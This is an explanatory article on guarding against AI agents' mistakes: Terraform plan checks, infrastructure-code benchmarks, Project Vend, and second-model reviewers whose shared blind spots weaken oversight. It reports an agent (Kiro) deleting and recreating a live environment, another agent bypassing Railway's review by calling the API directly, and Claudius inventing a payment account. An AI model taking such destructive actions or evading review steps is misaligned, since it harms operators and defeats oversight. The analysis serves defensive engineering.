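Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Reuters likewise describes the task only as "certain changes". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

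Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "not AI". It argues that a misconfigured role gave too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon also called the report that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service.

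The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and the role it used may have permitted the deletion. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, though an engineer would probably have hesitated to repair a live service by rebuilding it. To catch the problem, a check would have needed data showing that customers were using the environment and roughly how long rebuilding it would take. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which helps if the reviewer can see what a change will destroy.

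### Testing a plan before it runs

The exact command often doesn't show that. As *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes, approving a shell command doesn't establish which files it will delete. Terraform can list the effects in advance, which makes the following procedure possible:

1. The agent writes a new configuration but has no credentials that can change production.
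2. Terraform compares the configuration with its state file and the cloud, and saves a plan that lists every resource to create, alter or destroy.
3. Ordinary software applies rules to the plan.
4. If the plan passes, a separate program with the necessary credentials carries out exactly that plan.

Suppose the keyboard shop asks an agent to add storage for product photos. The agent writes a valid file for the new storage but overwrites the old configuration instead of adding to it. Terraform treats the configuration as a complete description of what should exist, so it plans to remove everything that is no longer in the file. The plan would add one resource, change none and destroy 214.

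The shop has two rules. No plan may destroy a resource of a protected type, and no plan may destroy more than 5% of all resources. In simplified Python:

```python
PROTECTED = {"database", "storage_volume", "backup"}

def allowed(plan, total):
    destroyed = [r for r in plan if "delete" in r.actions]
    if any(r.type in PROTECTED for r in destroyed):
        return False
    return len(destroyed) <= 0.05 * total
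```

The 214 resources include the order database, so the first rule blocks the plan. If they were all web servers, the outcome would depend on the second rule, and therefore on what the shop counts as "all resources":

| Resources counted | Total | Share destroyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in this configuration | 214 | 100% | Blocked |
| Everything in production | 1,000 | 21.4% | Blocked |
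| Everything the company runs | 5,000 | 4.3% | Passes |

The narrowest total is the safest, but it makes the rule very strict for small systems. In a configuration of 12 resources, deleting even one exceeds 5%. The shop could allow one or two deletions of unprotected resources regardless of the percentage.

The code also counts a replacement as a deletion, because Terraform lists it as both "delete" and "create". A rule that only compared the number of resources before and after would miss a plan to delete and recreate all 214, since the total stays the same. The limit should also cover several plans together, because ten plans that each remove 5% of the remaining resources remove about 40% in total.

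These rules would probably have stopped the deletion at DataTalks.Club, since "terraform destroy" also produces a plan, and that plan would have included a database. They wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because rules on a plan protect a system only if the agent can't change it in any other way. Railway's dashboard shows staged changes for review before they take effect, but the agent bypassed that review by calling the API directly.

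Checks for destructive changes inevitably raise false alarms, because shutting down an old test system legitimately destroys everything in it. Someone then has to approve the exception with credentials the agent can't use. A second model could check the plan, though it might make the same mistake as the first.

### Small changes and hidden effects

A check that counts deletions can't catch a harmful change to a single setting. An agent asked to cut storage costs might reduce how long the shop keeps database backups from 30 days to one. The plan would change one resource, or 0.1% of production, and add or destroy none. The counts would be the same if the agent opened the database to the public internet to fix a connection problem.

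The shop can write a rule for each such setting, such as a minimum of 14 days for backups, but somebody has to think of the setting first. A staged rollout wouldn't reveal the shorter backup period either, since nothing goes wrong until someone needs an old backup. A small change can also do a lot of damage. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which one misconfiguration in provisioning scripts on Google Cloud led to the deletion of the pension fund UniSuper's entire subscription. This disrupted services for over 620,000 members and caused more than a week of downtime. The paper doesn't attribute the error to an AI agent.

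A plan can also leave out consequences. Amazon's automated snapshots aren't normally listed separately in a Terraform plan, so a rule that protected backups but not databases could have allowed both to be deleted at DataTalks.Club. Some values, such as an address assigned by the cloud provider, don't exist until Terraform applies the plan, so checking a rule that needs one means waiting until then or assuming a value. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) had to correct rules in an existing benchmark that wrongly failed good configurations because such values were not yet known.

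### How often model-written infrastructure is right

Jouini's revised benchmark has 186 tasks in which a model writes Terraform code for Amazon's cloud. Each answer goes through Terraform's validation, then its planning step, then rules that test whether the plan contains what the task required. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) deployed the results of 153 benchmark tasks on Amazon's cloud. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) had models edit existing infrastructure code in 100 tasks and ran tests on the output without deploying it.

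| Benchmark and model | Valid | Plans or deploys | Does what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouini, GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 77.4% (plans) | 62.4% |
| Tarasova and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested | 34% |
| Zhang, Pan and colleagues, Claude 3.7, first attempt | Not given | 26.8% (deploys) | Not tested |
| The same after feedback | Not given | 98% (deploys) | 31.4% |

"Valid" means different things here. Tarasova and colleagues counted an edit as valid if it had the required format and fitted into the existing code. All these models have successors, which probably do better.

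The last two rows show that a template can deploy successfully and still lack necessary resources or settings. Across six models, 42.7% of the templates with correct syntax failed to deploy. Zhang, Pan and colleagues then gave the models error messages, and later an engineer's advice, until over 90% of each model's templates deployed. But in a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final templates had all the resources and settings an expert considered necessary.

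The deployment and intent figures probably understate the models' performance. The first-attempt score counts a template as a failure if it has extra spaces inside brackets. The most common error, at 14.7%, was a parameter without a value, but models sometimes left a value, such as an email address, blank on purpose because the request didn't supply it. The intent score depends on one expert's list, and a different but workable design might not match it.

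Jouini measured the effect of such hidden expectations. With documentation and up to three retries, GPT-4o still failed the final rules on 14 tasks. When it could read those rules, 11 of the 14 passed. Many had failed only because a rule required a particular name, such as "example", that the task never mentioned. A company that checks plans against its own rules should therefore show them to the agent, which will otherwise break conventions it had no way of knowing.

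The same experiment shows what retries do to the errors that remain:

| GPT-4o's failures by stage | First attempt | After retries |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 27 | 8 |
| Planning | 19 | 7 |
| Rules on the plan | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 55 | 29 |

Retries nearly halved the failures, but the share of failures that Terraform itself would accept rose from 16% to 48%, because more answers reached the last stage and could fail there. As an agent gets better at producing output that the tools accept, a larger share of its remaining errors can be caught only by a semantic check.

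Valid code can also fail security checks. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov, on valid code from seven models. With detailed security instructions, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's configurations passed Trivy but only 23.1% passed Checkov, so whether code counts as secure evidently depends a great deal on which scanner's rules a company uses.

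None of these scores measures the risk of an accidental deletion, so a model could do well on all three and still delete a production database while fixing something else. Zhang, Pan and colleagues started every test in an account with no existing resources, and Jouini's tasks also begin from nothing. Tarasova and colleagues' tasks include existing code that a model could damage, but their tests look for the components that the instruction describes.

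### Mining rules from other people's configurations

Writing rules by hand is slow, and cloud providers have many requirements that Terraform doesn't check. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, a system that finds such requirements automatically. It looks for patterns in about 6,000 public Terraform projects, using 84 templates such as "if one setting has this value, another must have that value".

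To discard coincidences, Zodiac calculates two numbers for a candidate rule "if *X*, then *Y*":

$$\text{confidence} = P(Y \mid X), \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y)}$$

Lift measures how much more common a setting is among one type of machine than among all machines. Azure spot machines, for example, are cheaper because Azure may take them back. If 98% of them have a setting for what happens then, but only 10% of all machines do, the lift is 9.8, which suggests a real rule. A description that appears on 98% of spot machines and 98% of all machines has a lift of 1, so the pattern isn't specific to spot machines. For rules that involve numbers, such as how many network cards a machine can have, GPT-4 fills in values that the projects don't contain.

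Zodiac then tests each remaining candidate on Azure. It deploys a small configuration that obeys the rule and a nearly identical one that breaks it. Both follow the other known rules. If the first works and the second fails, Zodiac accepts the rule. Qiu and colleagues ended up with 510 rules from about 9,800 candidates.

Researchers generated about 500 configurations that broke the rules Zodiac had learned from existing projects, then ran Terraform's own validation on them. Terraform flagged 11.74%, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and identified the actual violation in only about 4%. Zodiac's rules also exposed errors in 85 of those projects and in four examples in the official documentation for using Terraform with Azure, which its developers then fixed.

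Rules learned from common practice can wrongly reject valid but rare configurations, a weakness similar to anomaly detection's. Zodiac accepted a rule that every virtual machine needs a source image, because hardly anyone in its data attached an existing disk instead. This was one of 29 false rules among the 539 that had passed the deployment test. Further automatic tests exposed 17 of them, and Qiu and colleagues found the other 12 by hand.

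Zodiac's only evidence that a configuration is wrong is a failed deployment. Its rules can help the shop avoid a half-finished deployment, but they would not flag the plan that destroys the order database, because Azure would delete the database without an error.

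## Review by a second model

A rule tests only the conditions that a person, or a system like Zodiac, has written into it. A second language model can read a customer's message, a price and a purchase record together and judge whether they are consistent. Anthropic tried a version of this in its own office, after a first experiment in which one model ran a small shop alone.

### A shop that sold below cost

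Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

Claudius's worst losses came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without research, some below what it had paid. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. It offered employees a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced the end of discount codes, then brought them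 back within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

All of these values could satisfy a schema. A plausibility check that compares each price with the purchase cost would have stopped the sales below cost. The Coke Zero error is harder to catch with a rule, because whoever wrote the rule would have had to anticipate the free fridge. A reviewer that had read the customer's message could have caught the error.

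### A manager for the shopkeeper

In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) and gave it a manager, a second model called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, told Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions, and banned prices with a margin under 50%. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) gives these figures for the time after it arrived:

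| | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Requests for lenient treatment of customers, refused | Over 100 |
| Such requests, approved | About eight times as many |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager therefore approved about 89% of the requests. Some of these presumably deserved approval, but Anthropic doesn't report how many, so the 89% can't be read as a miss rate.

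The drop in discounts also looks better than it was, because a refund gives up the full price instead of part of it. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and grants 100 discounts of 25% and 20 refunds, at a cost of $450. If discounts fall to 20 and refunds rise to 60, the cost rises to $650. Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money despite the manager.

Other changes probably helped more. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes. Better prompts also helped reduce the discounts, and employees had grown tired of haggling.

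Anthropic attributes the manager's weakness to both roles running on the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, the manager calculated a total of $260 for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The arithmetic was right, but a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Neither model identified the problem, and an employee had to point it out.

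### What the reviewer sees and returns

Claudius reported to its manager in a chat channel, so the manager probably judged many requests on Claudius's own account of them. A reviewer can get more information than that. For example, a model might list a 49.90-euro keyboard at 47.90 euros, the price of another keyboard in the same email.

| The reviewer receives | What it can find out about 47.90 |
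|---|---|
| The record alone | The price is plausible for a keyboard |
| The record and the email | The email gives 41.93 before tax for this keyboard, which doesn't lead to 47.90 |
| The record, the email and tools | The exact price with tax, and the price in the manufacturer's list |

Tools help because models can misjudge calculations that software can do immediately. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares ways of using models to sort real security warnings from false ones. An agent with tools often ran a one-line calculation to find out which branch of a program would execute, while a model without tools could only read the code.

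A reviewer that is given the source may still not see all of it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests seven reviewers on tool-call arguments and deliberately shows them only the last few steps, with each tool response cut to 1,000 characters. Deployed agents trim their context in similar ways, and one OpenAI tool shortens older responses of more than 500 characters. If the keyboard's price comes after the cut, the reviewer can again judge only whether 47.90 is plausible.

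The reviewer can return a verdict, a score or a corrected value. A verdict is the easiest to act on, especially if it comes with a reason from a fixed list, such as "wrong product" or "tax missing". A score lets the shop choose how many false alarms to accept, but the shop first has to use known cases to find out what a score of 0.9 means. Applying a corrected value automatically is risky, because the reviewer may replace a correct price with a wrong one.

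Alternatively, the second model can extract the price from the email without seeing the first model's answer, and ordinary software can compare the two results. This prevents the second model from simply accepting a plausible number. The comparison works for prices and dates, but not for text that two models could correctly word in different ways.

When the two models disagree, the software can reject the update, try again, ask a third model or hold the update for an employee. It shouldn't treat the disagreement as proof that the first model was wrong. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from medical studies, examined discrepancies between the extracted values and reference answers. About 30% were model errors, and most of the others came from mistakes in the reference answers, differing conventions, ambiguous fields or the scoring.

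*Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses ordinary software to compare an agent's shell commands with what the installed tools accept. The full check caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones, always because it had failed to find a real option in a tool's help text. The software therefore blocks a command only when an error is certain, which catches half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. It reports other possible errors to the agent as warnings, and 7.0% of valid commands trigger one. The shop could similarly let a reviewer's objection block an update when a recalculation confirms it, and otherwise hold the update for an employee.

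### OpenAI's critics and Ciri

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. To test it, the researchers had contractors plant subtle bugs in the code, then compared CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with other contractors who reviewed it. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

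The models also reported far more trivial or invented problems. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, the same trade-off as lowering the threshold of any other check. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews that were about as complete as those from CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented problems.

OpenAI then ran the critic on answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Contractors rechecked the answers in which the critic reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave a rating that low in only 6% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% appears to cover only answers that the critic had flagged. The 24% also implies that about three-quarters of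 the flags did not reveal a serious problem.

The other early system, Ciri, reviews configuration files (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*). It gives a language model the file, a few examples of valid and faulty settings, and snippets of the program that reads the file. It asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. Using Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, Ciri found 45 of 51 real configuration errors in about a minute or less per file. Tests that ran the program found 41 and took between 20 minutes and almost four hours per file.

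Those 51 cases all contained an error, so they reveal little about false alarms. A second dataset had equal numbers of valid and faulty files. There, Claude 3 Opus caught 91% of the faulty files, and 65% of its flags were right. With equal numbers, these two figures imply a false alarm rate *f*:

$$0.65 = \frac{0.91}{0.91 + f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.49$$

The reviewer flagged about half of the valid files. If only 1% of files were faulty, as might be the case in practice, about 2% of the files it flagged would be faulty.

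Ciri was also best at errors that simpler checks can catch. Lian and colleagues scored its detection of each type of error from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Ciri averaged about 0.8 on wrong formats and out-of-range values, most of which a schema can catch, but about 0.3 on settings that conflict with one another or with the software version. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.04 on settings that have no effect unless another setting is switched on.

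In one example, the reviewer raised a false alarm over a unit. The program expected a fraction between 0 and 1, but the reviewer rejected a valid value of 0.01 because the document it was given wrongly described the setting's range as 0 to 100.

### Catch and false alarm rates in newer tests

Newer models make the same kind of mistake. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether reviewers notice that an answer cites an outdated document, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The reviewer saw the title, date and summary of both the old and new standards and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements. For half of the old standards, Shah and colleagues deleted the replacement from that record, so the old standard appeared to be in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each reviewer caught.

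| Reviewer | With the two texts only | With the texts and the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Adding a record with gaps made every reviewer worse. A simple lookup in that record catches none of the 24 errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only one. When the record was correct, the reviewers caught nearly everything, but so would a lookup. Describing the incomplete record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for all reviewers but Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

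For the shop, this suggests keeping the two checks separate. Ordinary software can compare the price with the manufacturer's list, and the reviewer can read the email without seeing the list, so that an outdated list can't cause the reviewer to drop an objection.

Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the reviewer gave the right reason. Many other tests report only how often a reviewer agrees with people. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises earlier work on tool calls for relying on agreement alone, and cites one benchmark with 87.1% agreement. A reviewer can score that high without catching any errors. If 5% of calls are wrong, a reviewer that approves every call is right 95% of the time.

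Whether reviewers are too lenient or too strict depends on the task, the model and the prompt. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) had 14 models judge whether programs had certain properties. Across nearly 7,000 judgements, they passed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. Models most often passed a violation because they hadn't considered an unusual case, which explained 44% of the misses. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by contrast, models often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. Claude 4.5 generally accepted few faulty programs, often no more than 6 or 7%, but rejected correct ones at a moderate to high rate.

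False alarm rates also varied widely in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), where models reviewed database queries. One DeepSeek model flagged 47% of the correct queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, and o3-mini none. But each model reviewed only 15 correct queries, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Reviewers do particularly badly when they see only the final answer. For the experiment that planted a wrong argument in an agent's first tool call, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that the planted errors raised the share of wrong results by 22.0 percentage points when a program scored the answers by recomputing the right ones, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three models scored them. The panel compared each answer with a description of the task, so it couldn't tell whether a temperature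 was for the right city. People had the same difficulty. In 18 cases where the program and a majority of three people disagreed, the recomputed data supported the program in 16 and the people in none. These reviewers all scored answers after the fact, and a reviewer that sees the argument before the call might do better.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A reviewer can't flag a mistake that it would make itself, unless something in front of it reveals the mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong:

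$$\text{agreement on errors} = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both models got wrong}}$$

In a set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, where questions usually had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

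Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, two models can both choose it without sharing any training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes the models' confidence into account. It starts with the observed agreement, the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. With *p₁(o)* and *p₂(o)* for the probabilities that the models assign to option *o*, this is an average over all questions:

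$$c_{\text{obs}} = \operatorname{average}\Big(\sum_o p_1(o)\, p_2(o)\Big)$$

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Let *a₁* and *a₂* be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and let each question have *k* options:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

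Suppose both models give the right answer an average probability of 80% on four-option questions. Unrelated models would then agree 65.3% of the time. If these two agree 75% of the time, *κ* is 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models had higher *κ*, meaning their mistakes were more alike. In a second experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

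One of their examples gives a rough measure of leniency. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, which got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If the smaller model was about as accurate without the options, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers. For a Llama model with an accuracy of 51%, the judge accepted 67% of the answers, including at least 16 of every 49 wrong ones. The judge was lenient with both models, but more so with the one from its own family.

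These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests with models that are now old, and extracting a price from an email is a different task.

### From shared errors to missed errors

Agreement when both models err is not itself a miss rate, because it leaves out how often the second model errs at all. Suppose a second model reads the shop's emails independently, and software flags every difference between the two prices. A wrong price passes only if the second model is also wrong and gives the same wrong price:

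$$\text{miss rate} = P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{same value} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

The 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues found corresponds only to the second factor. With that 60%, the miss rate is 18% if the second model is wrong on 30% of the emails that the first one misread, and 54% if it is wrong on 90% of them. The second factor may also be quite different for prices. Thousands of wrong numbers are possible, which makes a chance match unlikely, but only a few mistakes are likely, such as giving the price without tax or the price of the neighbouring product.

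For a reviewer that sees the first model's answer, the shop needs to know how many errors the two models share. Suppose the first model produces 200 wrong outputs and the reviewer misses 10% of them, which leaves 20. Now suppose that half of the errors are shared and the reviewer misses 80% of those. It misses 80 of the 100 shared errors and 10 of the other 100, which leaves 90. With *N* for the number of errors, *h* for the shared portion, and *m<sub>s</sub>* and *m<sub>o</sub>* for the miss rates on shared and other errors:

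$$\text{errors left} = N\,[\,h\,m_s + (1-h)\,m_o\,]$$

The catch rate has fallen from 90% to 55%, although the reviewer is as good as before at catching errors the models don't share. Adding another reviewer with the same blind spots barely helps. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models such a blind spot as an error for which no critic in a family has a signal, regardless of how many critics check the output.

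| Review | Wrong outputs left of 200 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, no shared errors | 20 |
| One reviewer, half of the errors shared | 90 |
| The same, plus a second reviewer with identical blind spots | 81 |
| The same, plus a check against independent data that misses 10% of any error | 9 |

The third row assumes that the second reviewer also misses the 80 shared errors, and one of the remaining ten.

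A shop could easily overestimate the reviewer's catch rate by testing it on correct prices with random digits changed. The models don't share such errors, so the shop would find a catch rate of about 90% and expect 20 errors where there will be 90. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted and natural errors as a key limitation of their study. The test should instead use mistakes that the first model has made.

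### The case for a reviewer, and its costs

The best reason to use a second model is that it can catch mistakes from context that no rule encodes, without anyone having to predict them. For example, it can notice that a customer wanted two vegan bowls and only one with avocado, or that a dealer's "offer" is actually the balance of a loan. It can also review a new kind of document the same day, while anomaly detection first needs past data.

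The main objection to review by a second model is that it may share the first model's blind spots, and the usual remedy is a reviewer from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models, supports this. Models gained little from checking their own answers or those of close relatives, because they accepted too many wrong ones. But changing families only partly solves the problem. In the larger dataset of Kim, Garg and colleagues, sharing a company and an architecture raised agreement on errors from about 40% to 54% for models of average accuracy. Chance would give 12.7%, so choosing an unrelated model removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

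Giving the reviewer independent data addresses the problem more directly. A reviewer from any model family can find the wrong keyboard price if it has an accurate price list from the manufacturer. Without such data, a reviewer that sees the same material may miss the same error, as GitHub's Copilot did when it reviewed Moonwell's code and didn't notice the missing multiplication.

Leniency is easier to manage if the shop measures it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on reviewers of agents that handle customers' transactions, argues for using a reviewer's known miss rate to correct the reported quality. The method is an old one from medical testing. With *q* for the share of outputs that the reviewer flags, *c* for its catch rate and *f* for its false alarm rate, the true share of wrong outputs is:

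$$p = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

In the shop's first example, the check flagged 1.089% of updates, with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. From these figures, the formula correctly estimates that 0.1% of updates were wrong. But if the true false alarm rate were 1.05%, the same flags would mean that only 0.04% were wrong, so the estimate is fragile when errors are rare. The formula also gives only a total and can't identify which updates the reviewer missed.

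Reviewers are also inconsistent. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, agreement between model judges and people ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of model and prompt, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shop should therefore keep the prompt fixed and retest the reviewer whenever the prompt or model changes.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer, as Ciri does, reduces random variation but can make the model even more likely to miss errors it usually misses. If each run independently has a 70% chance of catching an error, a majority of three catches it 78% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the majority catches it only 10% of the time. Flagging an update whenever any of the three runs objects would raise these figures to 97% and 49%, but would also raise a false alarm rate of 5% per run to 14%.

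Each run also costs money and takes time. One reviewer doubles the number of model calls, and three runs quadruple it. The shop can save by having ordinary software reject clear errors first, such as a price of 4,990 euros. It should still review records that look normal, though, because a plausible but wrong price like 47.90 is the kind of error it needs the reviewer to catch.

A reviewer can also do harm if it can overrule other checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) deals with analysis software that produces many false warnings about bugs in Android drivers. Letting a model decide which warnings to drop often removed more false alarms, but every model tested also discarded confirmed bugs. The proposed system instead has the model write code that supplies the missing context, checks that code automatically, and leaves the decision to the original analysis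 software.

The shop can similarly ask the reviewer for evidence along with its verdict. To clear a flagged price, the reviewer would have to return the passage and calculation behind it, and a provenance check would test both. If the reviewer writes only that the price seems reasonable, the update stays on hold.
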